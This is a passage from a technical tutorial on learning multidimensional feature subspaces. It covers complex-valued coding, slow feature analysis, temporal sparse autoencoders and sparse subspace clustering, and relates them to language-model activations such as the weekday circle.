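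| Frame | Coordinates of the code | Amplitude | Phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (−1.00, −1.73) | 2 | 240° |
| 2 | (0.52, −1.93) | 2 | 285° |
| 3 | (1.73, −1.00) | 2 | 330° |
| 4 | (1.93, 0.52) | 2 | 15° |
| 5 | (1.00, 1.73) | 2 | 60° |

Both coordinates change in every frame, although the film shows one grating moving steadily. The smoothness term adds nothing because it applies to the amplitude, which stays constant. It would add 2.34 per frame if it applied to the coordinates.

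The smoothness term also helps the model learn suitable pairs. If the two directions were only 60 degrees apart in phase, the amplitude needed to reproduce a moving grating would vary between 0.82 and 1.41 times the grating's strength. The smoothness term penalizes this variation, and gradient descent can reduce the penalty by moving the directions towards a quarter of a cycle apart.

### The filters it learned

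Cadieu and Olshausen trained the model on 20 × 20 pixel patches from films of animals in grasslands along rivers. They used 400 blocks of two directions each, so the dictionary had 800 directions for 400 pixels. The two directions in each block became small striped patches, roughly a quarter of a cycle apart. Together, the blocks covered positions and spatial frequencies evenly. Changing a block's amplitude made an edge fainter or stronger, while changing its phase moved the edge.

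Olshausen, Cadieu and Warland (2009), in *Learning real and complex overcomplete representations from the statistics of natural images*, found that the amplitudes changed much more slowly over time than the separate coordinates. When the image moved, the phase of a strongly active block advanced almost linearly with time.

Olshausen and colleagues also tested larger dictionaries. A tenfold overcomplete dictionary of single directions, trained on still images, split into three families: long ridges, round spots and gratings. When they used two-dimensional blocks and trained on films, the features remained striped patches in dictionaries up to four times overcomplete. They suggest that the additional families may not give smooth descriptions of moving images. The experiments differ in both the dictionary and the data, so we can't tell whether the blocks or the smoothness term made the difference.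 They do show that the method can learn sensible planes when directions outnumber dimensions, though at ratios far below the 32-fold ratio of the GPT-2 dictionaries.

Chuang (2025), in *A factorization model of V1 complex cells is selectively invariant*, learned approximately the same kind of filter pair without motion cues, which agrees with the ISA results on photographs. In some pairs, though, changing the phase produced a transformation other than a shift.

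Results on speech show more clearly that phase need not mean position. Młynarski trained the model, without the smoothness term, on 50,000 clips of speech in 27 languages, each 16 milliseconds long. Few of the learned pairs were copies of one wave a quarter of a cycle apart, and many combined waves of different frequencies, often with ratios at or near multiples of one half, as in the harmonics of a voice. Changing the phase of such a block changes the pitch or character of the sound as well as its timing. Młynarski restored the usual meaning of phase by adding a penalty that made both directions oscillate together, and the resulting dictionary performed about as well. But the penalty imposed that meaning, whereas on images it had emerged from the data.

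### A second layer for motion and form

When an object moves, the phases of many blocks change together. Cadieu and Olshausen therefore added a second layer that explains phase changes:

φ_g(t) − φ_g(t−1) = Σ_k V_gk w_k(t) + ν_g(t)

Each motion unit k has a fixed phase speed V_gk for each block and an activity w_k(t) that is usually zero. The noise ν_g follows a von Mises distribution, with density proportional to exp(κ cos ν_g), so errors of 359 degrees and −1 degree have the same density.

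In this layer, one motion unit can represent a shift of any whole image. When everything moves one pixel to the right, the phase of a vertical grating that repeats every 8 pixels advances by 45 degrees, and the phase of one that repeats every 4 pixels advances by 90 degrees. These phase speeds are proportional to spatial frequency and do not depend on which gratings the image contains. In coordinates rather than phases, the same shift would rotate every active code, which a sum of fixed patterns cannot express.

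Cadieu and Olshausen first trained the 400 blocks, then 100 motion units, and then both layers together. Some motion units moved the whole patch in one direction, and others moved only part of it, stretched it or warped it. Each unit produced the same kind of movement in patches with different content. The evidence is mostly visual. The paper shows examples but doesn't measure how many units fall into each class, and the purpose of some units remained unclear. The motion units also influenced the first layer. Olshausen and colleagues found that phases, which could be rather erratic, became much more regular when the motion units were included.

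The 2012 version adds a second set of units that learn form from the amplitudes. In the code that Cadieu published with it, these units train after the motion units, on the same first-layer codes. They learned to represent long contours, edges at several scales, textures and the borders between textures. The motion units use the phases of the same blocks, and the amplitudes and phases together still reconstruct the film.

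### Problems with phase

**Weak blocks have unreliable phases.** At amplitude zero the phase is undefined, and near zero a little noise can turn it to any angle. Suppose the noise in each coordinate has a standard deviation of 0.2. At amplitude 2, the typical phase error is about 6 degrees. At amplitude 0.5, we would read the wrong weekday about 28% of the time, because the error would exceed half the spacing between days. Cadieu and Olshausen leave out blocks with zero amplitude when they fit the motion units, but their formula gives a barely active block the same weight as a strong one. A block top-k gate removes many weak codes, but we should still check the amplitude before reading a phase.

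**Phase wraps around.** In the table above, the phase drops from 330 to 15 degrees between frames 3 and 4, although the grating moves as steadily as before. For the same reason, the ordinary average of 350 and 10 degrees is 180, on the opposite side of the circle. We can avoid this by averaging the vectors (cos φ, sin φ) or by comparing angles through their cosine, as the von Mises distribution does. Neither method recovers the number of complete turns. If the grating moved 5 pixels per frame, its phase would advance by 225 degrees, which looks the same as a move of 3 pixels backwards. Cadieu and Olshausen suspect that some of their motion units come from this effect.

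**Each block has its own arbitrary zero of phase.** Rotating a block's two directions within their plane adds a constant to all its phases without changing any reconstruction. Reversing one direction makes the phase run backwards. We therefore can't tell whether features in two blocks agree by comparing their phases, even if both are 40 degrees. The second layer uses changes in phase within each block, so the constant cancels, and it can learn a positive or negative speed for each block.

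To compare the phases themselves, we need a convention, such as placing Monday at zero and Tuesday at a positive angle. For two dictionaries trained on the same activations, we could find the rotation or reflection that best matches the codes of corresponding blocks. For striped filters, a natural convention is to define phase zero as a light stripe at the centre. Even with a convention, comparing phases in pairs may not be enough. Cadieu's *Probabilistic Models of Phase Variables for Visual Representation and Neural Dynamics* found that relationships between pairs of filter phases do not explain how phases line up along extended edges in photographs, and needed additional hidden variables to model this alignment.

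### The weekday circle

Engels and colleagues tested the polar reading of the weekday circle in Mistral 7B with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". They found a plane in which the days lie near a circle of radius 1. Within this plane, they moved the activation to points at 100 angles and radii from 0 to 2, and they replaced the rest of the activation with its average. The model's answers indicated that the angle encodes the day. This supports the polar reading for these prompts, although other experiments show that Llama does such sums differently.

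Another experiment by Gupta and colleagues supports treating the weekday phase as seven discrete values, unlike the phase of a grating. They moved Llama's activations around the ring at constant speed in layer 2 and measured the effect on later layers. The effect was small near each weekday and large between weekdays. The regions of low sensitivity extended inwards and outwards from each day, like spokes. Part of this pattern arises because the weekdays are separate words, but a weaker version remained when they removed those words from the output. Steering at layer 28, close to the output, gave a smoother response, so a smooth change in the answers does not prove that the phase is continuous.

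The time of day barely affects the weekday phase, and its main direction is at 88 degrees to the weekday plane. Moving activations off the plane, along the difference between "late" and "early", changed the predicted time by one to two hours.

Averaging activations can produce a phase that no single activation has. If half the prompts put the activation at Monday and half at Thursday, the mean lies halfway between Tuesday and Wednesday, at 22% of the normal radius. Gupta and colleagues therefore analysed the groups separately when they studied prompts that left two days possible.

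The shift that the surrounding text adds to all seven days can also change the phase. For example, Tuesday at radius 1 has coordinates (0.62, 0.78). A shift of 0.6 away from Monday moves it to (0.02, 0.78), where its phase of 88 degrees is closer to Wednesday's than to Tuesday's. Shifts of this size are typical in ordinary text. Gupta and colleagues corrected for them by putting all seven weekdays into the same sentence and subtracting the mean activation.

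### Features that do not fit one angle

As the measurements on DINOv3 suggested, many features need more than two dimensions. The direction of a code in a block of three takes two angles, like latitude and longitude, and a block of b needs b − 1. Fel and colleagues show a block for faces in which the nose and the eyes occupy different regions. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) explains and reproduces a spherical arrangement of celestial objects in language models. On a sphere, longitude is undefined at the poles, so an angle can be undefined even when the amplitude is large. The cone that Engels and colleagues saw has a similar problem. If a three-dimensional block contains both the weekday circle and the general intensity, we have to find the cone's axis before we can read the day as an angle around it.

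Another difficulty arises when one variable has several harmonics. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) traces the circle of months to a symmetry in how often two months occur together, which depends mainly on the time between them. This symmetry leads to coordinates that are sines and cosines of the month's angle θ and of its multiples, such as 2θ. The plane of cos θ and sin θ contains the familiar circle. In the plane of cos 2θ and sin 2θ, each month advances the phase by 60 degrees, so January and July coincide. For weekdays, the 2θ plane would keep all seven days apart but place Monday between Thursday and Friday.

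A dictionary with b = 2 needs a separate block for each harmonic. These blocks are active together, and each represents only part of the feature. For the first and second harmonics, we can test for this by subtracting twice the first block's phase from the second's. If the difference stays constant across many inputs, both blocks probably represent the same variable. The blocks don't need to share a zero phase for this test. One block's phase may decrease as the other's increases, so we should also test whether the second block's phase plus twice the first's stays constant.

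*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* predicts that the 365 calendar dates lie on Lissajous curves, the looping figures made by plotting waves of different frequencies against each other. A simple one, with coordinates cos θ and sin 2θ, looks like a figure eight. If θ is 0 on 1 January, the curve passes through the centre in early April and again in early October. The amplitude is zero on both dates although the feature is present. Because the two dates share a single point, no angle in this plane can separate them, and the block needs a third dimension.

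If the curve doesn't cross itself, we can describe a code by its position along the curve instead of its angle. Gupta and colleagues fitted a smooth closed curve through the mean activations of the seven weekdays, using all dimensions of the activation, and numbered the positions along it from 0 to 1. The curve doesn't have to be a circle or lie in a plane. But this method assigns a position to every point on the curve between two weekdays, whether or not the model uses that point.

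## Using time to decide which components belong together

Complex-valued coding penalizes changes in a block's amplitude but lets its phase turn freely, so the amplitude tends to change more slowly than the phase. This difference can also help identify which components form a block. The contents of a scene usually change slowly, while their exact positions on the retina change quickly. If several components vary quickly but their joint energy stays steady, they probably describe the same thing in different positions.

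In *Learning Invariance from Transformation Sequences*, Földiák (1991) trained a network on sequences of shifting patterns. Using a simple learning rule, the network learned to respond in the same way wherever a pattern appeared. He suggested that this may be how complex cells acquire their tolerance to shifts.

### Slow feature analysis

Wiskott and Sejnowski (2002), in *Slow feature analysis*, turned the principle into an optimization problem with an exact solution. Given an input x(t), we look for functions g_1, g_2, … whose outputs y_j(t) = g_j(x(t)) have the smallest possible

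Δ(y_j) = average over time of (dy_j/dt)²

under three constraints:

- Each output has mean zero.
- Each output has variance one.
- Each output is uncorrelated with all slower ones.

Without the second constraint, the slowest output would be a constant. The third constraint prevents outputs from duplicating one another and orders them by speed. Each output depends only on the current input, so a function can't become slow by averaging over past inputs.

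To solve the problem, we choose a finite list of basis functions, such as all coordinates of x and all products of two coordinates. We compute them for every time step and subtract their means, which gives a vector h(t). Every function in the family then has the form y = h(t) · w. Let B be the covariance matrix of h(t), and A the matrix of average products of its time derivatives. Then

Δ(y) = wᵀAw / wᵀBw

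and the vectors w that solve the problem are the solutions of the generalized eigenvalue problem Aw = λBw. The eigenvalue λ equals Δ, so the smallest eigenvalue belongs to the slowest function. Unlike the gradient methods for ISA, this calculation can't stop at a poor local optimum.

For data in separate frames, we replace the derivative with the difference between consecutive frames. Δ is then 2(1 − ρ), where ρ is the correlation between an output and its value one frame later. Δ is close to 0 for a very slow output and 2 for one whose consecutive values are uncorrelated.

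### Why the sum of squares is slowest

Suppose a grating again advances by 45 degrees per frame, but now fades in and out every 80 frames. Its squared amplitude is E(t) = 1 + cos(2πt/80), and an ideal pair of filters outputs c = √E cos φ and s = √E sin φ.

| Output | Δ |
|---|---|
| c or s | 0.59 |
| c² or s² | 1.20 |
| cs or c² − s² | 2.00 |
| c² + s² | 0.006 |

As in the energy model, the fast oscillations in c² and s² cancel in the sum, leaving only the slow change in E. Apart from a constant, every quadratic function of c and s is a weighted sum of c, s, cs, c² − s² and c² + s². These five are uncorrelated here, and the Δ of any combination is a weighted average of their Δ values, so no quadratic function is slower than c² + s².

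If we add c² to the squared sine output for a second, independent grating that behaves in the same way, Δ stays at 1.20. Slowness therefore identifies the right partner, but it can't separate the two gratings, because the sum of their energies is as slow as either one. A network with thousands of features probably has many whose strengths vary at similar speeds, and slow feature analysis could mix them freely. The method also needs the strength of each feature to vary over time. If the grating never faded, c² + s² would be constant, and the variance constraint would exclude it.

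The quadratic terms are essential. When Hyvärinen and colleagues allowed only linear functions of real video, the slowest ones were waves that filled the whole patch.

### Complex cells from moving windows

Berkes and Wiskott (2005), in *Slow feature analysis yields a rich repertoire of complex cell properties*, made 250,000 frames by moving a window of 16 × 16 pixels over 36 photographs. Between frames, the window shifted by a few pixels, turned by about 7 degrees and zoomed slightly, all at random. Each input was a pair of consecutive frames, reduced by PCA from 512 to 100 dimensions. These 100 dimensions give 5,150 linear and quadratic basis functions.

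They examined the 100 slowest functions, because later ones varied almost as fast as the pixels. Of these, 98 responded best to a striped patch and hardly reacted to its phase. As a grating drifted past, the ratio of the response's oscillation to its mean was at most 0.16, and physiologists class a cell as complex if this ratio is below 1. Some functions also had properties that the two-filter energy model lacks. For example, ten responded at least 20% less when the stripes became too long.

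The two remaining functions, which were also the slowest, represented the patch's average brightness and the square of that average. Brightness is a real property of the image but carries little information about the objects in it, so the slowest outputs are not necessarily the most useful.

Control experiments showed that the result depends on how the window moves. Shifts alone produced striped patches and phase invariance, while rotation alone produced circular patterns. Replacing the photographs with noise that had the same power spectrum made almost no difference. If this noise was normally distributed, as such noise usually is, ISA would have found nothing in it. A method that uses time can therefore find subspaces that ISA can't detect in shuffled data.

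Hyvärinen and colleagues object that the experimenters largely determined the temporal correlations by choosing the movements. In 2003, Hashimoto applied quadratic slow feature analysis to real video and found features only weakly related to complex cells. A variant that favours rare, abrupt changes over frequent small ones did better. Berkes and Wiskott suggest that her 8 × 8 pixel patches were too small for the movements in the video, or that her gradient method stopped at a local optimum. Until someone settles this, the real-video result is a reason for caution about text, where nobody can choose how one token changes to the next.

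Wiskott and Sejnowski also stacked several stages of slow feature analysis into a network. The network could learn invariance to position, size, rotation or contrast from only a few one-dimensional training objects, but its performance fell when it had to learn several invariances at once.

Two further problems arise if we want blocks for a dictionary. The first is that we would have to decide which filters to keep. A quadratic function is a linear term plus a weighted sum of squared filter outputs. If it had no linear term and exactly two nonzero weights, both positive and equal, it would be the squared norm of a block with b = 2. But most functions that Berkes and Wiskott learned also subtract some squared outputs. The second problem is the size of the matrices A and B. For activations with 768 dimensions, there are 296,064 linear and quadratic basis functions, so each matrix would have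 about 88 billion entries.

### Temporal coherence of energies

Another approach keeps the filters linear and looks for steadiness in their energies. Hurri and Hyvärinen, in *Temporal Coherence, Natural Image Sequences, and the Visual Cortex*, used it to learn both filters like simple cells and a grouping like that of complex cells. The first objective is to maximize

Σ_t Σ_k f(c_k(t)) f(c_k(t − Δt))

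where c_k(t) is the output of filter k, Δt is a fixed delay, and f is a function such as the square that measures strength and ignores sign. The outputs must be uncorrelated and have variance one. A moving edge can change a filter's output from positive to negative, but the output is often strong both before and after. If the delay is zero and f is the square, the objective becomes a standard measure of sparseness.

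Hyvärinen and colleagues report that training on 200,000 pairs of 11 × 11 patches, taken 40 milliseconds apart, produced small striped filters much like those from ICA. A delay of 120 milliseconds gave similar results. The filters gradually lost their shape as the delay grew to 480 and then 960 milliseconds, and random pairs of patches produced only noise patterns. This last control shows that the filters came from the temporal order and not just from the sparseness of single images.

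This objective treats each filter separately. To learn the grouping as well, a second model predicts the strengths of all outputs from their strengths one step earlier:

|c(t)| = M |c(t − Δt)| + v(t)

Here v(t) is new activity, and a large entry in row i and column j of M means that component j's activity tends to precede component i's. Training alternates between two steps:

1. Keep the filters fixed and estimate M, roughly as a least-squares prediction.
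2. Keep M fixed and adjust the filters to increase the sum of cov(|c_i(t)|, |c_j(t − Δt)|), weighted by the entries of M.

On video, M linked filters with similar orientations and nearby positions. ISA and topographic ICA require someone to choose the blocks or neighbourhoods in advance, but this method does not. In simulations, the estimated filters were fairly accurate. The entries of M had a larger systematic error, but it mostly preserved their order, and grouping depends on that order.

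The delay could also help group separate SAE latents for each weekday, which topographic ICA can't do because they are never active together. A text that mentions Monday may well mention Tuesday a few tokens later, and a matrix like M could detect this. But M would also link weekdays to months and times of day, so it would show which latents are related without proving that they share a subspace.

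### Bubbles of activity

The bubble coding model combines temporal coherence with the sparseness and neighbourhoods of topographic ICA. As in topographic ICA, rare random events set the scales of neighbouring components, and each component is its scale multiplied by independent noise. In bubble coding, each event also affects these scales over the following frames.

Suppose an event occurs at place 2 on a ring of eight components and spreads over five frames and to the two adjacent places. Components 1, 2 and 3 are active for those five frames, each changing sign at random, while the others stay inactive. The active region is a bubble in space and time. If we replace the neighbourhoods with separate blocks, all components of a block share one scale, and the model becomes a version of ISA whose blocks stay active for several frames.

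The model learned almost the same map from video as topographic ICA learned from photographs. Hyvärinen and colleagues therefore regard the model's value as mainly theoretical. They also argue that when still images and video lead to equally good explanations, we should prefer the simpler model of still images. By the same standard, a temporal method for network activations should find something that a method trained on shuffled tokens does not.

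### Tokens as frames

Unlike consecutive video frames, which show nearly the same scene, consecutive tokens are usually different words. A comparison is still possible because a language model's activation for one token also contains information from earlier tokens.

In *Priors in Time*, Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) projected each activation onto the space spanned by earlier activations and found that the previous 500 explained up to 80% of its variance. In Gemma-2-2B, one of the models they studied, activations have 2,304 dimensions, so 500 unrelated vectors would explain only about 22% of a random vector's variance.

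An ordinary SAE does not use this structure. Its loss is a sum of separate terms for each token, so shuffling the tokens would not change it. Lubana and colleagues show that this amounts to assuming that codes are independent over time and that the number of active latents has the same distribution at every position in a text. But they found that the activations' intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of independent ways they vary, rises steadily with position. A block top-k gate with a fixed k may therefore suit the beginning of a text better than its end.

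### Temporal sparse autoencoders

Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, reserve the first 20% of an SAE's latents for information that should persist. These latents alone must reconstruct the activation as well as they can, and the other 80% help with what remains. An additional loss makes the first group similar on adjacent tokens. Let a_i be the persistent latents for a token in text i, and a′_i those for the token before it. For a batch of N pairs from different places, the loss for text i is

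−log( exp(sim(a_i, a′_i)) / Σ_j exp(sim(a_i, a′_j)) )

where sim is the cosine, plus a matching term with the two tokens exchanged.

The denominator guards against constant features. If all codes were identical, every similarity would be 1 and the loss would be log N, or 6.91 for N = 1,000. Codes that match perfectly within a text and don't overlap between texts reduce the loss to 5.91. This is the minimum, because SAE latents are non-negative and their cosine similarity can't be below zero. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that a different formula might suit sparse, non-negative codes better.

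They trained SAEs on Pythia-160m and Gemma-2-2B, with about 16,000 latents, of which 20 are active per token on average. The table gives the results for Gemma. The Matryoshka SAE has the same division into 20% and 80% but no temporal loss, and the BatchTopK SAE has no division. Roughness is a latent's largest change between adjacent tokens, relative to the change in the activation.

| | Variance explained | Roughness, all latents | First 20% | Other 80% |
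|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal SAE | 0.75 | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Matryoshka SAE | 0.75 | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| BatchTopK SAE | 0.76 | 0.13 | – | – |

The temporal loss barely changed the average roughness. It mainly sorted the latents, putting slow ones in the first group and fast ones in the second.

Bhalla and colleagues then trained classifiers on the codes of exam questions. Classifiers using the temporal SAE's codes were clearly better than the others at identifying a question's subject and which question a token came from, and about as good at identifying the token's part of speech. For Pythia, replacing the contrastive loss with a plain penalty on differences between adjacent tokens lowered accuracy by 0.07 for the subject and 0.10 for the question, so preventing constant features matters in practice. Comparing each token with a random one up to about 25 tokens earlier raised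 accuracy for the question by 0.11 but lowered it for part of speech by 0.10. The choice of delay therefore influences which features the SAE learns, as it did with video.

The temporal loss did not reduce splitting. In a standard test, each feature was spread over an average of 2.19 latents with the temporal loss and 1.96 with the Matryoshka SAE, a small difference relative to the variation between features. Some latents also stayed active after the text switched to an unrelated passage. Bhalla and colleagues think the model may retain the old context, in which case the latents accurately reflect the model's state but are a poor guide to the current text.

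### Separating the predictable part

Lubana and colleagues divide each activation into two parts. An attention layer predicts one part from earlier tokens, and the code for this part doesn't have to be sparse. An ordinary sparse code represents the novel part that remains. Trained on a billion activations from Gemma-2-2B, this method explained 79% of the variance in activations on web text, the same as a BatchTopK SAE.

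To see what the predictable and novel codes represent, they split activations by frequency into slow and fast halves. They then measured, on a scale from 0 to 1, how closely the similarities between tokens in each code matched those in each half. The predictable code scored 0.75 for the slow half and 0.18 for the fast half, while the novel code scored 0.19 and 0.75. Ordinary SAEs scored between 0.35 and 0.37 for the slow half and 0.54 for the fast half.

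The predictable code is smooth partly because it averages over earlier tokens, and such an average changes slowly whatever the tokens contain. Slow feature analysis rules out this averaging by using only the current input. The predictable part also explains 11 to 17% of the variance on its own, although it accounts for about three quarters of the reconstruction's length. Perhaps much of it is an average vector that all activations share, which is easy to predict but uninformative.

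Other results are harder to explain this way. In 50 synthetic stories, the predictable code was much more similar within an event than between events, even after the researchers subtracted the average code. In conversations, it separated the user's tokens from the assistant's. In another test, the model read a random walk over a graph of words, and the researchers replaced the last token's code with that of a different word. Replacing the predictable code changed the model's predictions as the graph implied for four of nine words, but replacing the other codes never did.

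The method worked best in middle layers. In a layer about 81% of the way through Llama, the novel part accounted for most of the reconstruction. Lubana and colleagues think later layers discard context that is no longer useful for predicting the next token.

### Which features persist

Both studies suggest that the subject of a text, the current event and the speaker persist over many tokens. Part of speech, capitalization and word identity usually change from one token to the next. A slowness penalty on every block would therefore weaken or distort real features. For example, the weekday block may be strongly active on "Tuesday" and inactive on the words around it. Bhalla and colleagues reserve only part of the dictionary for slow features, which avoids forcing the weekday feature to persist.

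Neither method groups directions into blocks. The temporal SAE compares individual latents, and the predictable code is dense. A closer counterpart to the vision models would compare the norm of each block over time and let the code within the block change direction. When a diary moves from Monday to Tuesday, the cosine between the two weekday codes is only 0.62, but their norms can be equal. To test whether time helps form these blocks, we could repeat the training with randomly paired tokens. In the video experiments, this control produced only noise patterns.

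## Clustering data points into subspaces, and why summed features defeat it

Subspace clustering groups data points by the subspace they lie in, whereas ISA, topographic ICA and the slowness methods group components. Running PCA on each group of points then recovers its subspace.

### The union-of-subspaces model

Subspace clustering assumes that the data lie in a union of subspaces. There are G subspaces, and each data point comes from exactly one of them:

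x = z_g D_g + ε, for a single block g

This is the block model with s = 1. We don't know how many subspaces there are, their dimensions, their directions, or which points belong to which subspace.

The model suits some problems in computer vision. If we track points on a moving rigid object through F frames of a film, the horizontal and vertical positions of each point form a vector of 2F numbers. The vectors for one object lie in a subspace of at most four dimensions. Photographs of one face in a fixed pose under different lighting lie close to a nine-dimensional subspace. Each tracked point belongs to one object and each photograph shows one face, so no data point is a sum of vectors from different objects or faces.

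### Sparse subspace clustering

A point in a b-dimensional subspace is a combination of b other points from that subspace, provided they point in sufficiently different directions. Elhamifar and Vidal's *Sparse Subspace Clustering* uses this to find out which points belong together:

1. For each point x_i, find the coefficients c_ij with the smallest Σ |c_ij| that satisfy x_i = Σ c_ij x_j. The point may not use itself, so c_ii = 0.
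2. Divide each point's coefficients by the largest of their absolute values, so that long and short points count equally.
3. Build a graph with one node per point, and link points i and j with weight |c_ij| + |c_ji|.
4. Apply spectral clustering. This uses eigenvectors of a matrix derived from the graph to give strongly linked points similar coordinates, then groups points with similar coordinates.

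The data thus serve as their own dictionary. For example, take three points on a horizontal line and three on a sloping one:

| Point | Combination with the smallest coefficients |
|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.25 × (4, 0) |
| (2, 0) | 0.5 × (4, 0) |
| (4, 0) | 2 × (2, 0) |
| (3, 4) | −0.25 × (−12, −16) |
| (6, 8) | −0.5 × (−12, −16) |
| (−12, −16) | −2 × (6, 8) |

No combination mixes points from the two lines. The second coordinate of a horizontal point is zero, so any contributions from the sloping line would have to cancel, which only makes the coefficients larger. The graph links (4, 0) to the other two horizontal points and (−12, −16) to the other two sloping ones, with no links between the two groups. Grouping points by distance would go wrong here, because all three horizontal points are closer to (3, 4) than either of the other sloping points is.

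A third line makes errors possible. Suppose we add (0, 1) and (0, 4). Rebuilding (0, 4) from its own line takes a coefficient of 4, but −0.25 × (−12, −16) − 0.75 × (4, 0) gives the same vector with coefficients whose absolute values add up to 1. If we first scale all points to length one, this sum is 1 for the vertical line and 2 for the mixed combination, so the method gives the correct result. The guarantees below assume this scaling.

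### When it provably works

Subspaces are independent if their dimensions add up to the dimension of the space they span together, as with two lines in a plane. Elhamifar and Vidal prove that the method then never links points from different subspaces, however small the angles between them, as long as enough points remain to span each subspace. Features in superposition can't all be independent in this sense, because their dimensions add up to more than d.

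For subspaces that are not independent but meet only at the origin, their theorem requires large angles. If θ is the smallest angle between a b-dimensional subspace and any other, √b cos θ must be less than the smallest singular value of the matrix formed by some b unit-length points in the subspace. That singular value is at most 1, reached when the points are perpendicular. Even with ideally placed points, θ must therefore exceed 45 degrees for planes and 60 degrees for four-dimensional subspaces.

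Soltanolkotabi and Candés (2011), in *A geometric analysis of subspace clustering with outliers*, proved a less restrictive condition. It compares how closely other points align with a subspace to how well the subspace's own points are spread:

1. Take all points of a subspace except x_i, add their negatives and form the convex hull. Its inradius r is the radius of the largest ball in the subspace that fits inside. It is close to 1 if the points cover all directions.
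2. Let v be the vector in the subspace with the largest inner product with x_i, subject to inner products between −1 and 1 with the subspace's other points. By linear programming duality, x_i · v equals the cost of rebuilding x_i from its own subspace.
3. Suppose v also has inner products strictly between −1 and 1 with all points outside the subspace. For any combination that rebuilds x_i, x_i · v = Σ c_ij (x_j · v), which is less than Σ |c_ij| if the combination uses an outside point. Using one therefore costs more than staying within the subspace.
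4. The vector v is at most 1/r long. It is therefore enough that the cosine between v and every outside point is less than r.

The seven weekday directions and their negatives form a regular 14-sided polygon with r = 0.97, so outside points need to be only about 13 degrees away from the relevant directions. Unevenly spread data are much harder to cluster. Suppose a plane contains two points 5 degrees either side of the horizontal and one vertical point. Rebuilding the vertical point from the other two takes coefficients whose absolute values sum to 11.5, and a combination of points from other subspaces may well have a smaller sum.

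The new condition allows subspaces to intersect. For points drawn at random from fixed subspaces, Soltanolkotabi and Candès measure closeness by affinity, the square root of the sum of the squared cosines of the b principal angles between two subspaces. Affinity is √b if the subspaces are identical and 1 if they share one direction and are otherwise perpendicular. The method works with high probability if the affinity is smaller than √b by a logarithmic factor.

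When the subspaces are also random, their dimension can grow almost in proportion to d, whereas the earlier condition allowed only about √d. In simulations with 10 subspaces in a 50-dimensional space, Soltanolkotabi and Candès found that the links stayed correct up to a subspace dimension between 7 and 10. The dimensions of 10 such subspaces add up to at least 70, so subspace clustering can work even when this total exceeds the dimension of the space.

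### Results on moving objects and faces

Elhamifar and Vidal tested the method on 155 videos with two or three motions each, and gave every algorithm the correct number of subspaces. Their method assigned 2.18% of the tracked points to the wrong motion on average, and made no errors in at least half of the videos. The angles between subspaces were always below 10 degrees, far smaller than the angles their theorem for non-independent subspaces would require.

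They also clustered photographs of up to ten people, with 64 photographs per person under different lighting. The table shows the average percentage of misplaced photographs:

| People | Sparse subspace clustering | Best of the other methods | Sparse subspace clustering after cleaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.86 | 2.54 | 0.06 |
| 3 | 3.10 | 4.21 | 0.08 |
| 5 | 4.31 | 6.90 | 0.07 |
| 8 | 5.85 | 14.34 | 0.06 |
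| 10 | 10.94 | 22.92 | 0.89 |

For the last column, they removed shadows and highlights from each person's photographs separately, which requires knowing who is in each one. The low errors show that the shadows and highlights caused most of the mistakes. When they cleaned all the photographs together, as one would have to in practice, the error for ten people was 11.46%, slightly worse than without cleaning.

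### Failures on suitable data

Even without false links, a graph can split one subspace into several clusters. Nasihatkon and Hartley (2011), in *Graph Connectivity in Sparse Subspace Clustering*, proved that, under certain assumptions, the points of a two- or three-dimensional subspace always form a connected graph, and gave a counterexample for higher dimensions. The weekday plane can violate those assumptions. If all activations for a given day have exactly the same direction in the plane, the sparsest way to rebuild one is from another activation for that day. The graph then has seven separate parts, and the method returns seven lines instead of one plane.

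Elhamifar and Vidal saw no disconnected subspaces in their experiments, but they suggest adding an l2,1 penalty as a safeguard. The penalty has one block for each data point, containing that point's coefficients in the representations of all other points. It favors representations that share a few common points, which connects the graph. If the penalty is too strong, it also connects different subspaces. Wang, Wang and Singh (2015), in *Graph Connectivity in Noisy Sparse Subspace Clustering*, repair the graph afterwards and prove that the resulting clusters are correct under certain conditions on the data.

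In simulations with three four-dimensional subspaces, Elhamifar and Vidal found large errors when the angles between the subspaces were small or there were few points. At small angles, adding points made the clusters worse because it also added false links between points in different subspaces.

Noisy points are not exact combinations of each other, so the method allows a reconstruction error and penalizes its square, as the lasso does. In *Robust subspace clustering*, Soltanolkotabi, Elhamifar and Candès (2013) prove that a variant of the method can recover the subspaces from noisy data.

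Elhamifar and Vidal's method can use any point to reconstruct any other, so a million activations involve a trillion possible coefficients. They left very large datasets to future work. An encoder with 16,384 blocks of three directions compares each activation with only 49,152 directions, however many activations there are.

### What happens when features add up

Suppose three features lie along the three axes of a space, and two are active at a time. Every point then lies in one of three planes, one for each pair of features. Subspace clustering could find these planes, but none of them is a feature. We would still have to intersect the planes to recover the axes.

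With more features, even finding the combinations becomes hopeless. In the synthetic data of Fel and colleagues, each activation is the sum of 4 features out of 128. The points therefore lie in up to

(128 × 127 × 126 × 125) / 24 = 10,668,000

different sums of subspaces. Fel and colleagues generated 300,000 training points, so about 97% of them should be the only point with their combination. If every feature had three dimensions, a sum of four would have 12, and the method would need at least 13 points from each combination, or about 139 million in total. Dictionaries for real activations allow far more combinations.

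The combinations also overlap heavily. Each set of 4 features shares 3 of them with 496 other sets. If all features are perpendicular and have the same dimension, the affinity between the sums of two sets that overlap this much is 87% of its maximum.

If no other point has the same combination of features as a given point, the method has to rebuild that point from points with different combinations, and the links it makes between points no longer indicate a shared subspace. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) make this argument in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* and therefore cluster dictionary directions instead of data points. Eldar and Mishali's theory also treats sums of blocks as a union of subspaces, with one large subspace for each combination, but it starts from a known dictionary, so it doesn't have to learn each combination separately.

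Clustering can at best find the dominant feature of each activation and treat the others as noise. If four perpendicular features are equally strong, any one of them accounts for only 25% of the activation's squared length. A feature three times as strong as each of the other three accounts for 75%, which might be enough for clustering to find it.

Experiments on language models fit this expectation. In *From Directions to Regions*, Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026) fitted mixtures of factor analyzers to 100 million activations from each of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. This method avoids comparing all pairs of points, but it still assumes that each activation comes from only one region. They used up to 32,000 regions, each with its own centre and ten directions of variation.

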